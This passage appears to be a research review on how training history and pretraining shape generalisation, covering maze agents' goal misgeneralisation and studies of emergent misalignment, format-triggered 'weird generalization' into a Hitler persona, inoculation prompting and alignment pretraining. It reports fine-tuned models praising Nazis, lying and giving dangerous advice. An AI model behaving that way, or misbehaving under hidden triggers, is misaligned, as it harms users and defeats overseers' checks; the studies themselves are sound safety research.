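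They tested this explanation with 100 new agents and a plain black background. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Their choices in this test explained 56% of the variation in how they chose between a yellow gem and a red line, so the explanation is incomplete. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had used only the green values of the pixels, it could not have seen the red line and should have chosen the gem.

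In a further experiment, 512 agents were trained to find a white line, which is visible in the red, green and blue channels of the image. Only one, Agent-439, was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. It may have relied on the blue channel, in which a yellow line on a black background is invisible, but this is only a guess.

Developers who train 100 agents have about an 18% chance of getting at least one agent of a type that occurs once in 512 runs. A single case leaves the true frequency very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found Agent-439 by searching many measurements for anything unusual. The search found several agents unlike any of the others, which is more important than Agent-439's particular preference.

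### Preferences after one and two stages of training

These agents all trained on a single goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when an agent trains on one goal and then on another. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

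Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave them 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents with various combinations of goals and "distractors", objects that earned no reward. For all 298 agents, they measured which of two objects the agent reached first, using 100 mazes for each pair. The tests also included green objects and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs.

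Training did not reward agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. They calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the other quarter. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of those pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, although the predictions were based on each agent's other choices and not on its training history.

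Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, which may be because the maze walls were also black. But the result depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. This may partly explain why different experiments find different preferences between colour and shape.

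An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Both agents had the same final task, which involved neither blue nor diamonds.

When two goals shared a feature, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The agent already earned the reward by going to red objects, so it had less to learn about crosses. The two-feature model showed a similar effect when it was first trained on examples with only one feature.

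The order of training mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross was in the second goal than if it was in the first. When the goals had no feature in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict these preferences. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, written w, and simulates how training changes them.

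The method describes each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The value of an object to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of numbers that controls how quickly agents come to value each feature and how training on one feature affects another. If an agent can choose between objects a and b, the predicted probability that it reaches a first is

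exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1).

The 1 represents the possibility that it reaches neither object.

All ten numbers in w start at the same value. For a stage with one goal and no distractor, let p be the probability that the agent reaches the goal, which is exp(v) / (exp(v) + 1). The method then changes w in small steps to increase

p + τ · h(p), with h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is 1/2 and stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. A number τ sets the balance between the two. Each step changes w in proportion to

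(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, w keeps moving in the direction Sᵀφ until v reaches 1/τ. Any second stage starts from the w that the first one produced.

Finally, the method compares its predictions with the choices of real agents and adjusts S, τ and the common starting value to reduce the error. There are only 57 adjustable numbers, all shared across agents. Predicting a new agent's preferences requires only the list of goals and distractors from its training.

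A simplified example shows how the method produces order effects. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, all values start at zero, and 1/τ = 2. Training on a red cross raises its value from 0 to 2, adding 1 to red and 1 to cross. If the next goal is a red diamond, its value is already 1 because it is red, so training only needs to add another 1, split equally between red and diamond.

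| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In both two-stage cases, the agent values the shape from its first goal more than the shape from its latest one. If the goals were instead a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end up with a value of 1, whatever the order.

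Agents learn some features faster than others. If all values start at zero, Brown and Young's fitted numbers imply that shape contributes about 67% of the value of a red cross but only about 44% of the value of a red diamond. This matches the different preferences of the two agents. The mechanism resembles the effect of scale in the two-feature model.

### How well the predictions work

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler versions of it. The table shows the average prediction error, measured as KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. For the first column, they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time and predicted the preferences of agents with those histories. For the second, they fitted the method only to agents trained in one stage and predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages.

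| Version of the method | Error on held-out histories | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Features can't affect each other | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method can therefore partly predict preferences from the training history alone, even for a kind of history it wasn't fitted to. Giving every outcome the same probability is an easy standard to beat. The comparison with the version that uses only the last stage is more informative, because it shows that earlier training matters.

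When the method was fitted to all the agents, it correctly predicted in 87.71% of cases which of two objects an agent would choose more often, again excluding near-ties. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79.03%. Both figures are for agents used to fit the method, but the prediction error was only about 1% higher on held-out histories, so overfitting is probably a small problem.

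The errors also have a lower limit, because no method that gives each object a single score per agent can fit the choices perfectly. Even scores calculated directly from each agent's choices leave an error of 0.092. The full method has an error of 0.151 on the same data, which is about 79% of the way from the error with equal probabilities to this limit.

Ignoring order increased the error only slightly on held-out histories. Some of these histories came from agents with only one stage of training, and many of the others came from agents whose two goals had no feature in common, so order could make little difference. On two-stage agents alone, the version that ignored order had a 9% larger error. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their method may not capture them fully.

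### Bias, luck and training history

In Brown and Young's results, the goals an agent had trained on earlier clearly mattered. This counts against the only bias being a fixed preference for simple programs that fit the current task, since agents with the same final goal should then have ended up with roughly the same preferences. The results are more compatible with a fixed preference that applies to the whole training history, because the version of the method that ignores order does almost as well as the full method. That version still requires knowing which features agents learn quickly, and these aren't obviously the simplest ones, since a cross is not simpler than a diamond in any obvious sense.

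Random seeds complicate the claim that a learner's bias determines its behaviour outside the training distribution. The bias may only give each program a probability, and the seed then determines which program a run produces. In CoinRun, agents seem to have been very likely to learn to go right, so the seed hardly mattered. The seed made an important difference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, where several ways of detecting the line were likely.

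Brown and Young trained each agent with just one seed. They argue that the symmetries among their many training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. But some of the remaining prediction error could come from luck that no method based on training history could predict, and some from faults in the method. Training many copies with the same history would help to separate the two.

The maze experiments are also much simpler than most practical applications. Brown and Young knew in advance that colour and shape were the relevant features, and could measure the choices of 298 agents to learn how each feature affects training. Developers of a large model may not know which features to list, and can't afford to train hundreds of copies. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for more complicated goals. D'Amour and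 colleagues' medical models and McCoy and colleagues' language models show that the seed also affects behaviour outside mazes, but those models are small by current standards. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a correct explanation of a trained model's behaviour may no longer hold if the developers retrain it with a different seed.

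## Language models: how pretraining shapes what fine-tuning teaches

Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. They then *fine-tune* it by adjusting the same parameters on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning therefore starts from the concepts the model learned in pretraining, and these concepts form part of the inductive bias of fine-tuning.

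In the two-feature model, a feature three times as large as the other supplied nine tenths of the prediction. The strength of a pretrained concept can have the same effect as the size of a feature. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice has to raise a model's score for such answers by 10 points. Each unit of weight on a strong, general concept of harmful advice adds 3 points, and each unit on a weaker concept of harmful medical advice adds 1. Gradient descent starting from zero weights stops at weights of 3 and 1. The general concept then supplies 9 of the 10 points, and because it applies to every subject, harmful answers on other subjects also gain 9 points.

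Weights of 0 and 10 would fit the medical data equally well without affecting other subjects. But their squares sum to 100 instead of 10, so this narrow solution is much further from the starting point. A pretrained model acts as a prior for fine-tuning in the sense that it makes some ways of fitting the new data much easier to reach than others.

### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this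 *emergent misalignment*. *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on 8 selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model.

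Betley and colleagues also used two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but users had explicitly requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset led to broad misalignment in the original tests, so the effect depended on the context in which the assistant wrote the insecure code, not only on the code itself.

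Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, while correct advice in the same areas did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously absurd advice.

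Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Fine-tuning on written answers might teach a malicious character through many small details of wording, but a reward is a single number and can't convey them. The researchers concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

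They looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

### What the stated purpose changes

Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for flawed teaching material gives the assistant an innocent reason to write flawed code, whereas undisclosed flaws point to malice. A small invented example shows how this would work if fine-tuning followed Bayes' rule.

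Suppose a learner starts with three possible descriptions of the assistant: helpful everywhere (98.9% likely), malicious everywhere (1%), or malicious only when it writes code (0.1%). The helpful assistant accidentally writes insecure code for 1% of ordinary requests, while each of the others writes it for 50%.

| Insecure answers seen | Helpful everywhere | Malicious everywhere | Malicious only in code |
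|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64.3% | 32.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |

After three examples, the helpful assistant is very improbable, but the odds between the two malicious descriptions are still 10 to 1 because the examples don't distinguish them. If the user has asked for insecure code, all three assistants are equally likely to write it, so the probability of the helpful one stays at 98.9%. Stating a purpose therefore changes what the examples are evidence for without changing the prior.

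Later experiments complicate this explanation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset with seven random seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers surrounded the same questions with talk of preparing class materials, as in the training prompts, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero in both tests. In GPT-4o, the effect of the educational wording was only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, at least, the innocent purpose restricted misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data, rather than preventing it entirely.

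Nadaf looked for the effect of purpose in the first fine-tuning update of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For 75 groups of prompts unrelated to code, he calculated how far the update would shift probability from aligned answers to misaligned ones. Insecure code caused a larger shift than the same code with an educational purpose in 69% of the groups, but the average difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both. The measure can isolate the effect of purpose when the code is identical, but it can't rank datasets by how harmful they are, because harmless conversations produced a larger shift than insecure code did.

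After 375 updates, the models' actual answers didn't show the expected difference. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational versions. The original control result may therefore not hold for smaller models.

Another of Nadaf's experiments fits the Bayesian explanation better. When he spread a fixed amount of bad training data across four domains instead of one, broad misalignment increased more than the data's greater variety could explain. In the example with three assistants, bad medical advice would similarly be evidence against the hypothesis that the assistant is malicious only in code.

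### A narrow and a general solution to the same data

These experiments compare models trained on different data, but measuring a bias between solutions requires comparing two solutions that fit the same data. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues made this comparison in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), following their earlier work on models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

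Ordinary fine-tuning on the bad advice produced the general solution. To get a narrow one, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. They compared how well each solution fits the data for a given size of parameter change (*efficiency*) and how well that fit survives small disturbances to the parameters (*stability*). The general solution did better on both. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison as support for the view that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task.

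However, because the two solutions differ in efficiency, their training errors aren't exactly equal at every stage of training. In the example with two weights, both solutions can add the required 10 points if the weights can be any size. But if the squares of the weights can sum to no more than 10, the medical weight alone can add only about 3.2 points, while the two weights together can add all 10, so the general solution has the lower training error. A developer who stops early or penalizes large changes will favour the general solution partly because it fits the training data better.

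*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports two solutions with almost identical task accuracy in a different setting, where one model learns from another's outputs. After standard fine-tuning, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time, with a task accuracy of 99.87%. Adding a penalty that took effect only when the model moved too far in a direction linked to the unwanted trait reduced misalignment to 6.45%, with a task accuracy of 99.88%. Standard training therefore did not find a better-behaved solution that had almost the same accuracy. The two solutions may still differ in training loss, which also depends on how much probability the model gives to each answer.

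Penalizing every change in the model's output probabilities worked less well. The strongest such penalty reduced misalignment to 3.57%, but accuracy fell to 87.55%. If a general penalty produces a narrow solution that fits less well, comparing that solution with the standard one doesn't separate the effect of inductive bias from the effect of the difference in performance.

Nadaf tried to block the general solution inside the model. Before harmful fine-tuning, he had the model read identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The difference in internal activity gave him a small set of directions that distinguished the two characters. When he removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the character directions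 to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

Blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. A narrow solution may have been too hard to find without those directions, or blocking them may have interfered with learning in other ways.

Nadaf also tested whether fine-tuning takes this route because the pretrained model can move along it without affecting what it learned earlier. If so, the loss should be unusually flat in these directions, but the total curvature was about seven times that of random directions. Something else must make the general solution easy to reach in this model.

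### Characters and similarity to the training data

A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning then changes which character the assistant resembles. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how this explanation applies to fine-tuning on insecure code, which is more typical of malicious, subversive or sarcastic characters than of a competent assistant. The same paper argues that fine-tuning may also make the model worse at keeping characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the explanation also doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

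Changes inside the models give the idea some support. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and roleplay in every model it examined, and weakened features for refusal and empathetic language. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

Li and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation, that misalignment spreads to prompts similar to the training data. They fine-tuned six openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts was from the average representation of the training prompts. Afterwards, they had another model score how harmful the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset,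 the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so closer prompts generally got more harmful answers. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

They calculated these correlations from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network. Both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts in a typical layer, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

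*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, even though the content was the same. It also found that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts that set the same kind of task, such as tutoring, than between prompts on the same topic.

Li and colleagues' results are evidence against a single "evil" direction common to all training data. They took an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction that distinguished its misaligned answers, which reduced misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. When they instead removed the corresponding direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's misalignment rose to 15.28%. This seems hard to reconcile with Nadaf's finding that characters in four domains share the same few directions, but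 he extracted those directions from a different model before harmful fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues extracted theirs afterwards.

Pretraining is just as important when misalignment is explained by similarity, because Li and colleagues measured similarity in the pretrained model's own representations. Another pretrained model could place the same prompts closer together or further apart. Their method predicts where a pretrained model's bias will lead it to generalise what it learns in fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain how that bias arose.

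In a late 2025 study of what they called "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. The training data also included 3,000 ordinary, harmless examples. The fine-tuned model normally behaved as usual, but in the unusual format it acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked the resulting models for their name in this format, 31% of answers contained "Hitler".

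The model connected the 90 favourite things in the examples to a person it had learned about in pretraining, and so picked up that person's opinions, which were not in the examples. Memorising the 90 favourite things separately would also have fit the examples.

### Changing the bias on purpose

In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then use the model without that instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish examples, the fine-tuned model reliably answered in French without the instruction.

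Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the model would already speak Spanish when told to, the Spanish examples create little pressure to change how it speaks without the instruction. As evidence, they found that an instruction mentioning the security flaws reduced misalignment from training on insecure code, but a very similar instruction that left them out did not.

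Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code. It also worked for a dataset in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for recorders played out of tune. Training on these harmless tastes without the instruction had also caused misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case.

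*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions were often too weak to make a model produce bad advice before fine-tuning, possibly because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and got more misalignment by asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation by training models on the Hitler examples with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of ten models gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With it, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often made the models answer as Hitler. After "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies of a model that differed only in random seed never claimed to be Hitler, while others did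 so 90% of the time.

Inoculation therefore seems to have replaced one choice between equally good programs with another. The examples showed the behaviour only after the added instruction, so they couldn't determine what the model should do after a similar instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts restore a suppressed behaviour more strongly if the model represents them similarly to the original instruction. Similarity of representation predicted the effect better than similarity of wording.

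Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the original instruction again, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment that similar and opposite instructions had caused. Other models did not improve reliably.

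Developers can also change the bias earlier, by changing the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI increased misalignment. Later training weakened these differences but did not eliminate them. Changing the pretraining data resembles changing a prior more closely than inoculation does, because the later training data can stay the same. Another method, *conditional pretraining*, keeps undesirable text but labels it, so that a model can learn to associate that text with the label. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such labels improved alignment.

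*Character training* shapes the assistant's character after pretraining. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) provide a public method in *Open Character Training* that combines a written set of principles with synthetic text in which the model reflects on its own character. They describe it as more effective and controllable than instructions or direct changes to a model's internal activity. Early training had lasting effects on the goals of Brown and Young's small agents. If the same is true of language models, the character a developer establishes first could influence what later fine-tuning teaches.

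### A prior or ordinary learning

Ordinary learning may explain part of emergent misalignment. Insecure code is evidence of malice, so a model that becomes malicious after training on it may have learned what the examples suggest. This would explain why the stated purpose matters, and why training on correct advice causes no misalignment. It would not fully explain why the misalignment extends beyond code, because undisclosed flaws in code are evidence that an assistant behaves badly when it writes code but don't show how it would answer a question about history.

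Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations is a better test, because those conversations are evidence that the assistant is not malicious everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on such mixtures. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions no more than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than 2.1%. The models had learned from the harmless conversations, as the ordinary-learning explanation predicts.

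However, misalignment returned when the researchers asked the same questions but requested the answers as Python strings. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the misalignment rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. No training example contained a misaligned opinion in Python format. The mixture was consistent with an assistant that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well, and also with one that becomes malicious whenever a prompt looks like code. The models behaved like a blend of the two, and the examples alone can't explain why they behaved so much like the malicious one.

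A dataset of recipes produced a similar result. Only the fish recipes contained poison. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

Most plausibly, the examples rule out the original assistant, and pretraining influences which of the remaining candidates replaces it. There is less support for the claim that these candidates fit the data equally well, since a narrow solution may fit slightly worse than a broad one when training stops. These experiments also used models weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and the differences between GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen models suggest that the results may not carry over unchanged to stronger models.

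More evidence can overcome much of the bias. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, which eliminated misalignment on their test questions. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless conversations and also tested GPT-4o with the request for Python strings. With that request, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

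## Whether bias only breaks ties or competes with performance

When a narrow solution fits the fine-tuning data slightly worse than a broad one, the effect of a learner's inductive bias depends on how bias and performance combine. On the *tie-breaker view*, training first selects for performance, and inductive bias only chooses among the best performers.

Let V(l) be the performance of a program l, and let K(l) be whatever the bias penalizes, such as the program's length in bits. On the tie-breaker view, a learner prefers l to l′ if

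V(l) > V(l′), or V(l) = V(l′) and K(l) < K(l′).

A rule that uses bias only to break ties in performance is called *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Under such a rule, a program that scores 0.9001 beats one that scores 0.9, even if the bias favours short programs and the higher-scoring one is a million bits longer.

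### The mouse and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region at the upper right, between 1 and 16 squares wide. In any region wider than one square, an agent that only goes to the corner will often miss the cheese, so going to the corner no longer earns as much reward as going to the cheese. The researchers were somewhat surprised that agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

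A participant in an online discussion objected to the tie-breaker view, citing one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region. The participant argued that if reward took strict priority over bias, training should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese, since this earns more reward than going to the corner. But when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent did not reliably go to the cheese or the corner.

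*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the same network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In some mazes, it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

Three distances helped to predict the mouse's choice: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. A statistical model based on them was right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance still helped after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so cheese that is close in a straight line seems to attract the mouse even when the walls make the route long.

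Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels in the middle of the network that track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the mouse's most probable move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The network therefore represents where the cheese is and often uses this information, even though the mouse sometimes heads for the corner.

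The critic concluded that the network has several goals that become active in different situations, rather than a single goal compatible with its training. "Go to the top-right region" could not be that single goal, because it doesn't specify what to do on arrival, and going there would often earn no reward.

### Why the maze network doesn't refute the view

The experiment does show that "cheese or corner" was too short a list of candidates. But the lexicographic rule applies to programs, and a program need not pursue one simple goal. For example, a program that heads for the top right and turns towards the cheese when close could reach it in the training mazes about as reliably as one that always seeks the cheese. The two would differ clearly only when the cheese is outside the top-right region, which never happened in training.

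The trained network seems to resemble the first program. According to *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, it was trained until the reward stopped improving, and it reliably reached the cheese in the training mazes. A later analysis of the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found many channels near its output that indicate a direction to move in. These directions lead to the cheese when it is inside the 5 × 5 region, but often point to the top right when it is outside.

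Always going to the cheese would therefore have earned more reward than going only to the corner, but not clearly more than the network's actual behaviour. If the network earned about as much reward in training as a perfect cheese-seeker would have, the tie-breaker view allows that bias determined which of the two training produced.

In a related discussion, someone similarly argued that several factors can influence the mouse even if it acts optimally for some reward function that matches the real one in training. The critic replied that one can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour. Most functions that match the real reward in training would not lead the mouse to the top right or to the cheese in a new maze, so one picked at random would hardly ever produce the observed behaviour. The critic had predicted, before seeing the results, that the mouse would tend to go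 to the top right and look for cheese there. This is a good argument against treating all the tied programs as equally likely, but it doesn't show that bias can outweigh reward.

### When the proxy really does earn less

A better test would use training levels that penalize the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games in which they could set the share of such levels. In one, the cheese was in the top-left corner in most training levels and elsewhere in the rest. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores lower in training than one that always goes to the cheese, so a strictly lexicographic learner should choose the cheese however rare the levels with cheese elsewhere are.

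With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, the agents instead kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The agents still did well on the ordinary levels, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

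These results count against the strict view as a description of how training works. They are weaker evidence that training traded a clear loss of reward for simplicity, because the learners' experience may have barely reflected the loss. A reinforcement-learning agent learns only from its own experience. Once a mouse heads straight for the corner, it seldom comes across cheese elsewhere, so it rarely gets the reward that would teach it to seek that cheese.

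Training for much longer made the agents in the dish game slightly more robust, so part of the problem was that training stopped too soon. Developers deploy the program their actual search finds, even if a perfect search would have found the cheese-seeking program, as a defender of the tie-breaker view could argue. Russell and Subramanian's learning theorem likewise allows a small shortfall.

### Programs that memorize

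One reply to the critic was that nobody should hold the strict view, because under it a program that memorizes its training data would almost always win.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and 20 of the labels are wrong. A program with a good rule for recognizing cats matches 980 labels. A program with the same rule and a list of the 20 exceptions matches all 1,000. The lexicographic rule uses bias only to break ties, so it selects the second program, however long the list makes it, even though the list is useless for new photographs.

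A learner that weighs fit against length would judge the two programs differently. Suppose the first program assigns a probability of 98% to the label its rule predicts for each photograph. It then assigns the whole set of labels a probability of about 2^(−141), while the second program assigns it a probability of 1. Memorizing the exceptions therefore improves the fit by 141 bits. But specifying which 20 of the 1,000 photographs are exceptions takes at least 138 bits, and the program also needs instructions for using the list. If those instructions take more than 3 bits, the learner prefers the program without the list.

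The reply works against the strict view only if "performance" means the score on the training examples. If it means expected performance over the whole environment class, the memorizing program has no advantage, because its list doesn't help with new photographs. But a learner can observe only the training score, so it needs some bias to avoid fitting the mistakes in the data.

### Free energy

Singular learning theory, which builds on the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a formula for this trade-off. It covers Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can compute the same function.

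The *free energy* of a region of similar parameter settings is F = −ln Z, where Z is the sum, over all settings in the region, of the setting's prior probability times the probability it assigns to the training data. A region with lower free energy is more probable after training, and a difference of 5 makes it about 150 times as probable. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calls this choice between regions "internal model selection".

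For a large number of examples, the free energy of a region is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, and L is the average loss per example for the best setting in the region. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. nL therefore measures how badly the solution fits all the training data.

λ is the *learning coefficient*, which measures the solution's complexity. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains it through the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. (A logarithmic factor can also appear, which adds a smaller term to the formula.)

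For example, suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². The loss is within a tolerance ε = 0.01 of the minimum when w is between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval of length 0.2. If we reduce ε to 0.0001, the length falls to 0.02. The length shrinks as the square root of ε, so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, the length falls only from about 0.63 to 0.2, and λ = 1/4. The second solution has more room around it because small errors in w raise the loss less.

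This also explains the term λ log n. After n examples, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum have lost most of their probability. The volume of the remaining settings is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

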